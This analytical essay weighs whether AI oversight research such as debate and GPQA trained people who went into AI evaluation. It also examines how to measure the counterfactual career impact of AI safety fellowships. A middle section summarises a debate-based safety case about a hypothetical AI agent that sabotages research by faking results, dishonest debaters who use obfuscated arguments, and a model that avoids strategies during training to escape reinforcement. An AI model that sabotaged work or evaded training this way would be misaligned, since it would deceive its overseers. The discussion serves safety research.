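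Rein later led the work on HCAST, a collection of software tasks that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's time-horizon study. Like GPQA, HCAST required finding people with a particular background and testing how well they did. Rein was also responding to what GPQA had left out. He told Filan that the usual way to show progress was to find questions that fewer and fewer people could answer. Models had become very good at those questions but still failed at fairly ordinary jobs with many steps. Measuring tasks by how long they take was meant to capture that difference.

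It is less clear that he needed an oversight project to learn how to do this. The New York debates drew their questions from QuALITY, an earlier reading test from the same university, which used much the same method as GPQA. QuALITY classed a question as hard if most people got it wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but everyone got it right with unlimited time. GPQA used people with degrees in other subjects instead of people short of time. Richard Yuanzhe Pang, who led QuALITY, was also an author of GPQA. Michael had worked on collecting language data for his doctorate before he helped run the debates, and the software for collecting the debates is stored under his name.

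Language researchers at the university already knew how to write questions, check them on two kinds of people and throw out the bad ones. Oversight research added an unusually strict requirement, that a capable person with time and the internet should still fail. Rein may have learned most of these skills from colleagues who would have taught him the same things on another project. But without research on debate, he and his colleagues might have had no reason to build this test.

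### Rules that a liar should lose by

Debate researchers also had to practise protocol thinking, which means designing rules so that a dishonest player loses even if the judge cannot tell who is lying. Barnes gave Filan the example of two physicists who each accuse the other of a mistake. A judge who knows no physics cannot tell which accusation to examine, but the debaters can, so the rules let a debater give up a small part of their score to choose the next point of dispute.

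If each choice loses a debater one point and exposing a mistake earns ten, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can make three choices to reach it and still finish seven points ahead. A dishonest debater can make as many choices as they like, but if the opponent has made no mistake, they will never earn the points back. Without the penalty, a dishonest debater could steer every debate towards a pointless question and force a draw. Barnes worried about draws as much as defeats, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

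The fee does not help against obfuscated arguments, the long arguments that still beat cross-examination because neither side could locate the error. Barnes gave the example of a debater who argues that a huge number must have no factors because the opponent cannot name any. The number does have factors, but finding them would take far too much computation. She admitted that her group had not firmly established how well people could construct such arguments. They had written several, reviewed them and become pessimistic.

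The problem appears again in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and Irving worked on such arguments at the institute. Researchers break the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something they can check, such as a proof or a test result. The sketch concerns an imaginary AI agent, slightly better than people at research, that works inside an AI company and might sabotage its studies, for example by faking results.

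The agent would work in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, send back something like a research paper, and then have its surroundings wiped. Its developers would train it through debate. The argument for its safety makes four main claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. That share will not grow much in use, because the training continues.
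4. The few remaining errors cannot do unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim rests partly on arithmetic. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and would need 20 bad ones to sabotage the research, an error rate of 0.1% would allow it about one. Wiping the data centre is meant to stop errors from adding up between runs. The argument would fail if a single bad action could be catastrophic, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

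Barnes's work matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues cite her account of obfuscated arguments, which they identify as the main way debate could fail to find the truth. Their answer is a new form of debate in which one AI breaks its case into smaller claims and another assigns a probability to each. The rewards are meant to ensure that an AI no longer gains by hiding a flaw, even when neither side can find it.

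The new method works only where small changes in the probabilities leave the final answer unchanged, and it gives no answer for other questions. It also makes the iceberg trick possible again, because a debater could use one word in two senses in different parts of the argument. Barnes's group had dealt with that through cross-examination, and Buhl and colleagues hope that later methods will combine the new method with cross-examination.

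They conclude that current techniques do not support a strong safety argument. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that the training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

Ideas from the debate experiments clearly passed into this document. Irving is one of its four authors, and they thank Barnes for her comments. It is harder to show that the experiments taught anyone the skill, because Irving was designing debate rules before they began and Barnes says cross-examination was mostly not her idea. She had been looking for a way to hold debaters to their earlier claims, and Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require. That field has a long tradition of rules for catching a dishonest player.

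The safety case comes from engineering. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues take their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, and their diagrams follow an existing notation. They mark possible "defeaters", facts that would undermine a piece of evidence. Looking for defeaters resembles looking for loopholes in debate, but here too the researchers could have learned the skill elsewhere. Buhl, the lead author, had already co-written a more general paper on safety cases for AI in 2024.

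Some specialists doubt that AI researchers have fully learned the engineering behind safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers tend to write one to justify a system that already exists. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which covers training and continued use as well as the finished system. If the criticism is broadly right, however, experience with debate prepared people to justify a system but left them with a good deal to learn about finding and reducing its hazards.

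### What Rein and Barnes say about it

In a 2026 interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, host Tim Scarfe asked Barnes and Rein when they had realised that existing ways of evaluating AI were inadequate. Rein said the realisation came mainly from thinking about scalable oversight. As models take on work that is long or needs special expertise, people need some way to trust the results. He said this was a major motivation for GPQA and "what really got me started on evaluations".

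Barnes gave a broader reason that did not mention debate. She said that AI was clearly important and that the world did not understand it well enough. People could not agree on what current models could do, let alone what later ones would do. Benchmarks had suggested that models were at PhD level when they were still not much help in practice.

Rein's answer is more convincing because it matches what Bowman wrote about GPQA at the time, three years earlier. But Scarfe had just introduced him as the creator of GPQA, which would have brought that project to mind. Rein was also explaining what had interested him in the subject, not where he learned to research it. He could have worried about scalable oversight without joining a project on it, though in his case the two went together.

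Barnes's answer to Scarfe was about her motives, and people can learn a great deal from a job that had little to do with why they took the next one. In 2021 she told Filan that she had already stopped working on debate, and she described its aim as getting a model to reveal everything it knows. METR takes a rather different approach, testing what a model can do by giving it tasks. Her account does not particularly support the idea that debate led her to evaluation, but it leaves open how much she learned from running the debate experiments.

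Thomas Kwa and Ben West led the time-horizon study, and Becker and Rush led the productivity trial. None of the four is an author on any of the five oversight projects, so experience of such a project was evidently not essential for leading this kind of work. However, they did this work at an organisation that Barnes runs, so some of what she learned from the debates may have reached them through her.

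## Would they have joined safety teams anyway?

Barnes and Rein already had ties to AI companies, and they might have ended up measuring AI models without ever running a debate. If they had not gone into that work, someone equally good might have done it instead.

A project can fail on either point. Suppose ten former research assistants hold safety jobs. If six of them would have found such a job anyway, the project changed four careers. If an equally good candidate was available for half of those four jobs, the project added two people to the field:

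10 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 2

A placement rate gives only the ten. The other two numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured either for a real oversight project.

Nobody seems to have published even a placement rate for oversight projects as a group. The nearest evidence comes from general AI safety fellowships, where a minority of participants work on oversight. Fellowships choose newcomers through open applications, whereas more than half of the oversight authors traced earlier already worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Fellowship placement rates are therefore a reasonable guide for students who join an oversight project from outside, but a poor one for someone like Irving.

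### What the fellowships report

Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company to work full-time on safety. If past cohorts include nearly all of the 200, that is about 70 people. Anthropic had earlier reported over 40% for its first cohort. But the programme started with only 10 to 15 places, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, so five to seven hires would have been enough to pass 40%, and one person's decision could account for the fall from 40% to 35%.

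Anthropic selects the fellows, supervises them for four months and then decides whom to hire, so the fellowship is partly a long job interview. Some of the people it hired this way might have got in through an ordinary application. But Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, so it may also be finding people it would otherwise have rejected on the basis of their CVs. The 35% is consistent with both possibilities. It also covers every research area in the programme, from scalable oversight to computer security.

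In 2024 MATS, the mentoring programme that two of the 2024 debate paper's authors attended, surveyed people from its first four rounds, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of the 72 people who replied (a 46% response rate), 78% were working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing research independently. Someone who funded the programme to staff safety teams would care mainly about the 49%, or about 35 people.

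The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not answer. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS itself describes the 123 respondents to a later survey as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats their views on what the programme did for them as subjective.

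MATS also followed up with the people who stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024. Of the 36 participants, 18 took part in surveys and interviews about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had not found a job. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded, although one person got a technical job outside safety at a frontier lab.

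This result tempers the more optimistic figures. These people had been through the main programme, had their research plans approved by reviewers and raised their own funding, but still could not get the jobs they most wanted. However, the sample is tiny, and the follow-up took place in December 2024, before Anthropic's fellowship had started. Moving from a fellowship into a frontier lab may be much easier now.

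More recently, MATS has said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Chris Clay found a similar figure for nine fellowships, including MATS, by reviewing 647 public profiles. He called his result preliminary because he used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide what counted as safety work. He also estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni, since he could find only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who had left the field might well have removed the fellowship from their profile.

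Clay's data probably date from around the start of 2026, though one later account puts them in January 2024. He had 218 profiles from MATS, and his estimate of the share of fellows they covered implies a total of about 446, the number MATS gave when recruiting for summer 2026.

| Group | People behind the figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | 10 to 15 places planned | Over 40% joined Anthropic |
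| Anthropic Fellows, past cohorts | Up to about 200 | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 of about 157 | 49% in alignment jobs or internships, 29% independent |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time on safety, 17% without a job |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | 647 profiles | About 80% in AI safety |

Clay also found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, so two programmes can count the same person as a success. If she would have got her job after either programme alone, neither was necessary, even though both can truthfully report the placement.

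### Seventeen programmes without a comparison group

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their own results. The programmes included MATS, Anthropic's fellowship and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses. None of the 17 had published any comparison group, followed up its rejected applicants, or fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

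Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the live page. Her audit covers only what programmes had made public, so some may have done better work privately. The audit also prompted at least one organisation outside the 17, the training camp provider ML4Good, to release an impact assessment that included a response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good's staff said they would aim to include one for their next cohort.

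Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them asked their participants. MATS, for example, reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Because this figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many chose "probably". Another question gives a better idea of how much the programme changed, with 10% of alumni saying that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% saying by one to six months.

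Thirty per cent of alumni told MATS that they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, in which case MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and presenting that as the effect of its training.

Her suspicion is reasonable, but willingness to work unpaid is only a rough guide to who would have succeeded without a programme. The people on the MATS extension were also highly motivated, and three of the 18 who replied were out of work five months later. Motivated people may keep applying without being hired, so a programme could still make a difference to someone who was always going to try.

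Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal was to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the sole reason anyone got hired. He pointed out that MATS pays less than a full-time job at a safety organisation and is less prestigious. He reasoned that its strongest applicants would have taken such a job if they could easily have got one.

This is a fair point about the moment when someone applies, but it doesn't show that the person would have failed to get a job six months later. It therefore supports a claim about how quickly people enter the field more than a claim about who enters it. Thomas-Walters answered that speed is easier to study than Kidd's reply implied, because researchers can observe the time until a first safety job for both accepted and rejected applicants.

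Kidd also had practical objections, mainly to another reader's suggestion that MATS choose among its best applicants by lottery for one round. He wrote that mentors volunteer their time and choose the fellows, and that the best mentors will work only with the strongest candidates. He also expected transformative AI within a few years. If so, a weaker cohort would be a serious loss, and results that took 6 to 18 months might come too late to be useful.

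Thomas-Walters replied that urgency favoured the study she had proposed, which would use past applications. Nobody would have to randomise anything or ask a mentor to take a fellow they didn't want. Kidd's objections to a lottery are serious, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

Kidd also mentioned that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, had carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS. If so, MATS's funders may know more than the public does. Outsiders cannot tell whether those investigations included a comparison group or relied on more careful versions of the same surveys.

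### How a near-miss comparison works

The simplest study of this kind compares applicants a programme only just accepted with those it only just turned down. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. Applicants who scored 71 are probably not much better than those who scored 69, so if the two groups' careers later differ, the fellowship is a likely reason.

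Researchers would carry out the comparison in this order:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
2. Take the applicants within a few points of the cut-off on both sides.
3. Find out what each of them is doing, ideally using someone who doesn't know who was accepted.
4. Compare the two placement rates.

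Even close to the line, though, accepted applicants are slightly stronger on average. Suppose the chance of a safety job rises by two percentage points for every extra point of score, whether or not the person gets in, and suppose the fellowship itself adds ten percentage points. If an applicant exactly on the cut-off would have a 45% chance without the fellowship, then:

chance of a safety job = 45% + 2% × (score − 70) + 10% if accepted

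If scores are evenly spread, rejected applicants scoring 65 to 70 average 67.5 and have a placement rate of 40%, while accepted applicants scoring 70 to 75 average 72.5 and have a rate of 60%. The gap is 20 percentage points, twice the real effect, because half of it comes from the difference in scores.

Regression discontinuity can remove that half. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of rejected applicants and another to those of accepted applicants, then measure the jump between the two lines at the cut-off. In this example, the line for rejected applicants reaches 45% at a score of 70 and the line for accepted applicants starts at 55%, which gives the correct answer of ten points. Using a narrower band would also help. Comparing only applicants within one point of the cut-off would shrink the simple gap to 12 points, but it would leave a small sample.

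The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. If the organisers raise a favourite's score from 69 to 70, the people just above the cut-off are no longer like the people just below. Researchers usually look for unexplained bunching of scores above the cut-off, and they check that age and earlier publications don't jump there.

Thomas-Walters thought AI safety fellowships were well suited to this approach because it is hard to predict who will do good research. She cited a senior researcher who had rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Scores that noisy would still separate strong applicants from very weak ones, but the ranking of applicants near the cutoff would be close to chance.

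MATS already has much of the data. To review its own selection, MATS (2026) combined applications from five cohorts with mentors' evaluations and alumni publications. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. The roughly 600 with the highest written scores advanced, and mentors then ranked those who had applied to work with them. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted people further down the rankings.

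The written score's cut-off, at about 600th place, is the wrong one to use. Passing it only let applicants approach mentors, and on average one in five of those who passed received an offer. The people just above the line probably had an even smaller chance. Hardly any of them took part, so a difference between their later careers and those of applicants just below the line would be almost impossible to detect.

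It would be better to compare the last person on a mentor's list to get an offer with the first on the waiting list than to compare accepted and rejected applicants with similar scores. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the score predicted only moderately well whom mentors would rank. When an applicant ranked by at least one mentor was paired with an applicant ranked by none, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors evidently considered things that the score missed, so applicants with similar scores could still differ in those ways. Comparing neighbours on one mentor's list would remove many of these differences.

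Another difficulty is that some rejected applicants apply again. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants, or 26%, had applied to an earlier cohort. Some people who narrowly miss one round will get into the next, or into another fellowship, and so receive much the same training as the people they are compared with. The study would then measure the effect of getting in this year instead of later, which is smaller than the effect of getting in at all.

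Researchers can partly correct for this. Suppose an offer raises the share of people who ever do a fellowship from 20% to 80%, and the share in safety jobs by six points. The offer changes whether 60% of people take part, so among those people, doing a fellowship raises the share in safety jobs by about 6 ÷ 0.6, or ten points. The correction works only if an offer has no effect on people who would have done a fellowship either way.

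A lottery would avoid most of these problems, because only chance would decide who got the training. To make the lottery less unfair to the losers, one participant in the discussion of the audit suggested giving them certificates saying they had qualified but lost the draw. The certificates would also help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the credential, since both groups could show employers much the same credential but only one would have had the training.

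### Exceptional people

One objection to Thomas-Walters's proposal came from someone who had worked on ML4Good. He said that a camp for 15 people exists mostly for the best three, who might have more impact than the other 12 combined. The organisers take 15 because they cannot be sure who the best three will be, and because a larger group costs less per person. But the best three usually have high scores, so comparing the 15th and 16th applicants would leave them out.

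Thomas-Walters accepted that her design measures the effect only at the cut-off. She wrote that this would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. However, she thought a programme might make its greatest difference to applicants near the cut-off, because the most impressive ones are the most likely to have got into AI safety without help.

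She is probably right about who enters the field. But exceptional people can benefit in other ways, and a small change to a very productive career can matter more than an entire average one. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who founded the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. Another alumnus, who helped found the research group Timaeus, thought something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS probably brought it forward by more than a year.

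If both claims are right, these two effects could outweigh everything that happened to people near the cut-off, and no near-miss comparison would detect them. But both are guesses by founders about their own lives, with no rejected counterpart to check them against. Supporters of oversight projects have the same problem with Barnes, their best example, because these methods are worst at handling a single unusual career.

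### How many people a study needs

The number of people involved is a more basic obstacle. Suppose a project's trainees have a 60% chance of a safety job and otherwise similar people have a 40% chance. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using the usual test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. The number needed in each group is:

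n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.5 in the first square root is the average of the two placement rates. The study therefore needs about 97 trainees and 97 comparable people who missed out. If the trainees' rate were 50% instead of 60%, it would need about 388 in each group, because halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number required. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because researchers also have to estimate the slopes of the two lines.

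No oversight project is anywhere near that size. The five projects examined earlier had 38 authors in total, many of them already established. With ten trainees and ten near-misses, a result of six placements against four would be very weak evidence that training made a difference, because the trainees would finish at least two placements ahead about a quarter of the time even if everyone in both groups had a 50% chance of being placed.

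One solution is to combine programmes. Ten fellowships that each contributed ten people from either side of the line would provide about enough people for the first example. But the result would describe the average fellowship, so a very good programme could go unnoticed among several useless ones. To learn about oversight in particular, researchers would need to pick out the fellows who worked on it, which would reduce the numbers again.

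Many oversight projects never had a list of scored applicants, so they cannot be studied by comparing applicants. OpenAI's existing employees did its debate and weak-to-strong work. For such projects, researchers can only ask who else might have been given the work and what that person did instead.

### Young doctors at the National Institutes of Health

Researchers in other sciences have tracked rejected applicants for decades, and one of the best studies concerns a training programme. Between 1965 and 1975, thousands of American doctors applied to spend two or three years doing research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A place counted as military service, so it kept those who were accepted out of the Vietnam War. Alumni later called themselves the "Yellow Berets", an ironic reference to the army's Green Berets.

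The records of rejected applicants seemed to have been destroyed until an archivist found boxes of index cards in 2015. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) used the cards to trace 3,075 men who had reached the interview stage, of whom 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. The study lost track of only 13 applicants, compared with 85 people missing from the MATS survey.

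After their training, 69% of those who attended took research jobs, compared with 46% of those who did not. But the NIH had chosen people with better records, so part of this 23-point gap is a selection effect. There was no score with a cut-off, so Azoulay and colleagues could not use a regression discontinuity and used weights instead.

They first estimated each applicant's chance of selection from his medical school, earlier publications, academic honours and similar information. They then gave more weight to applicants whose result was surprising. In the simplest version, a rejected applicant with an estimated 80% chance of selection counts as five people (1 ÷ 0.2), while one with a 20% chance counts as 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). After weighting, the accepted and rejected groups have similar recorded backgrounds, so any remaining difference between them is easier to attribute to the programme.

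With these adjustments, attending raised the chance of taking a research job by an estimated 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on the method. The effect on publications shrank more. Before the adjustments, attendees appeared to publish 93% more papers over their careers, and afterward the figure was about 60% to 68%. Roughly a third of the apparent publication benefit therefore came from differences the researchers could measure between people who attended and people who didn't.

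They could not adjust for anything that interviewers noticed but did not write down. They argue that this probably mattered little, partly because unstructured interviews predict performance poorly. The results also held among the 1,829 applicants who had published nothing before applying, for whom the NIH had little evidence of research talent. Attendees' later work also had a distinctive style, with more laboratory research and more clinical trials that built on it. A credential alone would not easily explain this difference, which gives some support to the idea that intense early training teaches lasting skills.

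This is the most encouraging evidence for the talent argument, but the comparison with oversight projects is far from exact. Many of the doctors had applied to avoid the war and would otherwise have spent their careers treating patients. A typical applicant to an AI safety fellowship already wants to work on safety and can try another programme if one rejects her, so the NIH had more scope to change people's careers. Its programme also lasted two or three years, while Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, and the draft led unusually many able people to join it.

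The size of the effect is therefore unlikely to carry over to AI safety. The closest match may be someone who entered an oversight project from another field in 2018 or 2019, stayed for several years and had few other ways into the field. The effect is probably much smaller for a student choosing between several fellowships in 2026.

### Dutch researchers who just missed a grant

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) had the hard cut-off that the NIH study lacked. The Netherlands' main research funder ranks recent PhD graduates who apply for its €250,000 early-career grants and funds everyone above a line. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

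| Later outcome | Just won | Just missed |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also collected about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. The grant made a large difference to their careers but had no measurable effect on their publications or citations.

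Part of the explanation is that fewer of the losers applied for the next grant, although they had not left academia or moved abroad. Among those who did apply, 25% of the losers (10 out of 40) and 44% of the winners (26 out of 59) succeeded. The difference in application rates therefore accounts for five to eight points of the 16-point gap between the losers' overall success rate of 10% and the winners' 26%. The rest may come from reviewers who were impressed by the earlier grant, or from better proposals by winners who had more time and money to prepare them.

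Later work suggests that the Dutch gap is unusually large. When other researchers repeated the analysis for 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners received later funding, compared with 18% of narrow losers. They too found that winners were more likely to apply again. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study of early-career medical grants, found that winners had more research income but found no other difference in academic output across the whole sample. Women who won did improve their citations and influence in their field.

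These grants are for people who already know how to do research, so the figures are weak evidence about training. But the discouragement of being rejected may well carry over to oversight projects. Someone who narrowly misses a place may decide that safety research is not for her and stop applying. A near-miss comparison would then find a large benefit from the project, but some of it would come from the harm that rejection did to those who missed out. A funder could reduce that harm cheaply by telling people how close they had come, as Bol and colleagues suggest for grants.

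Replacement matters here too, because when an earlier winner gets a mid-career grant, another scientist does not. If the winner's research is no better than the other scientist's would have been, the first grant only moved later funding from one to the other.

Training programmes can also make this kind of comparison. Bredella, McGroarty and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, compiled promotions, grants and publication rates for both successful and unsuccessful applicants to a two-year research award at Harvard between 2008 and 2018. An AI safety programme with a few years of records could do the same if it had the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

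### Would someone else have taken the job?

Even a perfect study of rejected applicants would not show whether equally good people would otherwise have taken the same jobs, because it would not cover the other people who wanted them. Thomas-Walters found no evidence on this from any of the 17 programmes. The closest she found was a statement by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the employers in 15 placements it had helped to make had not otherwise been considering the candidates. That is a good reason to think the introductions mattered, but the employers might still have hired someone just as good.

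Employers are the obvious people to ask. When a team hires a former trainee, it could record who else reached the final round and what it would have done if she had not applied. It might have offered the job to the runner-up the same day, or left the post empty for six months. A hiring manager could answer in a few minutes, and the answer would be much more reliable at the time of hiring than five years later.

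At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said hiring was extremely selective, which MATS attributed to a shortage of senior people who could supervise junior staff. If a team can supervise only two newcomers, training a third good candidate does not create a third job. For most junior posts, a newly trained hire would then almost always take a job that another good candidate would have filled.

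But selective hiring can also mean that managers see large differences between candidates and would rather wait than settle for the second-best. In that case, a project that produced one outstanding researcher would help fill a post that might otherwise stay empty, while one that produced ten competent researchers would mainly add to the number of applicants. The interviews are consistent with both readings, and the answer probably varies between a popular research post at a frontier lab and an unusual one at a government institute.

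Even when an equally good researcher would otherwise have filled the job, a trusted mentor's recommendation can save time for an employer with hundreds of applications, though the time saved is worth much less than an extra researcher.

The objection applies differently to founders, since they create jobs instead of competing for them. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. Barnes is also a founder, and the question for her is whether someone else would have built an organisation like METR, and how soon. Apollo Research came out of MATS, so at least one other person was willing to try. If Barnes's work on debate led her to start METR, that work should get credit for how much sooner the field got such an organisation, and for anything METR has done better than its nearest substitute would have.

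## How large is the return compared with other ways to train researchers?

Someone who founds an organisation and an assistant who spends one summer on a safety team both count as one placement. To compare an oversight project with other ways of spending the same money, a funder needs to know how much working time the project added to the field. A convenient unit is the researcher-year, which is one person doing safety research for one year.

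### From placements to researcher-years

The added time is the product of four terms:

added researcher-years = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − r) × T

N is the number of people the project trained. p₁ is the share who go on to safety work, and p₀ is the share who would have done so without the project. r is the share of their jobs that an equally good candidate would have filled, so 1 − r is the share for which nobody else as good was available. T is the number of years the training stays useful.

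Suppose a project trains 20 people and 60% of them join safety teams, compared with 45% if the project had never existed. Equally good candidates would have filled half of the jobs, and the training stays useful for three years. All of these figures are invented. Someone who counts only placements gets 20 × 0.60 × 3, or 36 researcher-years. The corrected figure is:

20 × (0.60 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.5) × 3 = 4.5

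The naive count is eight times too high. The corrected count is sensitive to small errors because it depends on a small difference between two large shares: the trainees who joined and those who would have joined anyway. The project added 1.5 researcher-years if 55% would have joined anyway, but nine if 30% would have. With 20 trainees, nobody could tell from the placements which figure was right.

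Counting earlier entry can raise or lower the estimate. Twelve of the 20 joined safety teams, and nine of those would have done so anyway. If the project brought each of the nine in a year sooner, and half of them took places that someone equally good would have had that year, it added another 9 × 1 × 0.5 = 4.5 researcher-years, which doubles the total to nine. But if the other three would also have joined without the project, 18 months later, it gave the field 1.5 extra years of each person's work instead of three, and the original 4.5 falls to 2.25. Anyone who counts earlier entry therefore has to estimate how much earlier people joined.

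The formula also leaves out people who would have held the same job anyway but do it better because of the project. If the nine do 10% more useful work for three years, the gain is 9 × 0.1 × 3 = 2.7 researcher-years. Replacement doesn't reduce this gain, because they would have had those jobs either way. A project's value may therefore depend more on the skills it teaches than on the careers it changes, even though career changes are much easier to count.

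MATS offered fellows in its ten-week autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, or about $30,000 a person before housing, meals, travel and staff. At that price, training 20 people would cost roughly $600,000, which is about $17,000 per researcher-year on the naive count and $133,000 on the corrected one. Employers would also have to pay the researchers' salaries.

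### Two attempts to price training

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, published estimates for four kinds of student programme in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. It measured research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people fooling AI models with specially designed inputs. CAIS counted a professor's time as worth ten times a scientist's, and a PhD student's or an engineer's as worth a tenth of a scientist's. It also valued research 20% less for each year that passed before someone did it.

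CAIS estimated the benefit as the difference between the research each participant would do over a whole career with the programme and without it. Its simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Without the programme, they would have worked on subjects irrelevant to safety. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per million dollars. The full estimates also account for differences in ability, relevance and timing.

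| Use of the money | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
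| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The stipends are the closest match to an assistant's place on an oversight project. By this estimate they are worth twice as much per dollar as paying a scientist directly, so on paper training can compete with research. But the best student programme did about 70 times as well as the worst, so it makes little sense to talk about the return on training in general. CAIS put the cost of the stipends at $1,900 fixed, plus $48,000 that varied with the number of students. If those figures leave out the time of the researchers who supervised the students, the stipends look cheaper than they were.

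CAIS estimated that one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years because it assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, and small deductions for timing and productivity reduce that to 84.

Relevance is the weakest assumption. CAIS called its inputs first-pass guesses, mostly made after "a short moment of thought", and found that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. Someone who thinks debate is useless would give no credit for a trainee who stays in oversight research and a lot for one who leaves for a better subject, while someone who thinks debate is essential would do the opposite. CAIS's method can be used with either opinion but doesn't show which is right. Its rankings are somewhat more reliable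 than its totals, because allowing for career length and delay cut the value of both the stipends and the summer course by a factor of about 50.

The other attempt concerns the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, compared its costs and benefits from 1993 to 2025. They estimated that 36,800 students and postdocs would train there and valued the training by how much it would raise their later pay. In their survey of 384 current and former trainees from 52 countries, those already in jobs said their time at the collider had raised their salary by 9.3% on average.

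Florio and colleagues added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees moved into better-paid sectors such as industry. They applied the resulting 11.8% to typical American salaries over a 40-year career and discounted later earnings by 3% a year, which gave a total of €5.5 billion, or about €150,000 per trainee. This was the largest benefit in the study, equal to 41% of the collider's €13.5 billion cost. By comparison, papers by outside scientists who built on the collider's results, together with citations and downloads, were worth €277 million. The researchers assigned no value to future uses of the collider's discoveries because nobody could predict them.

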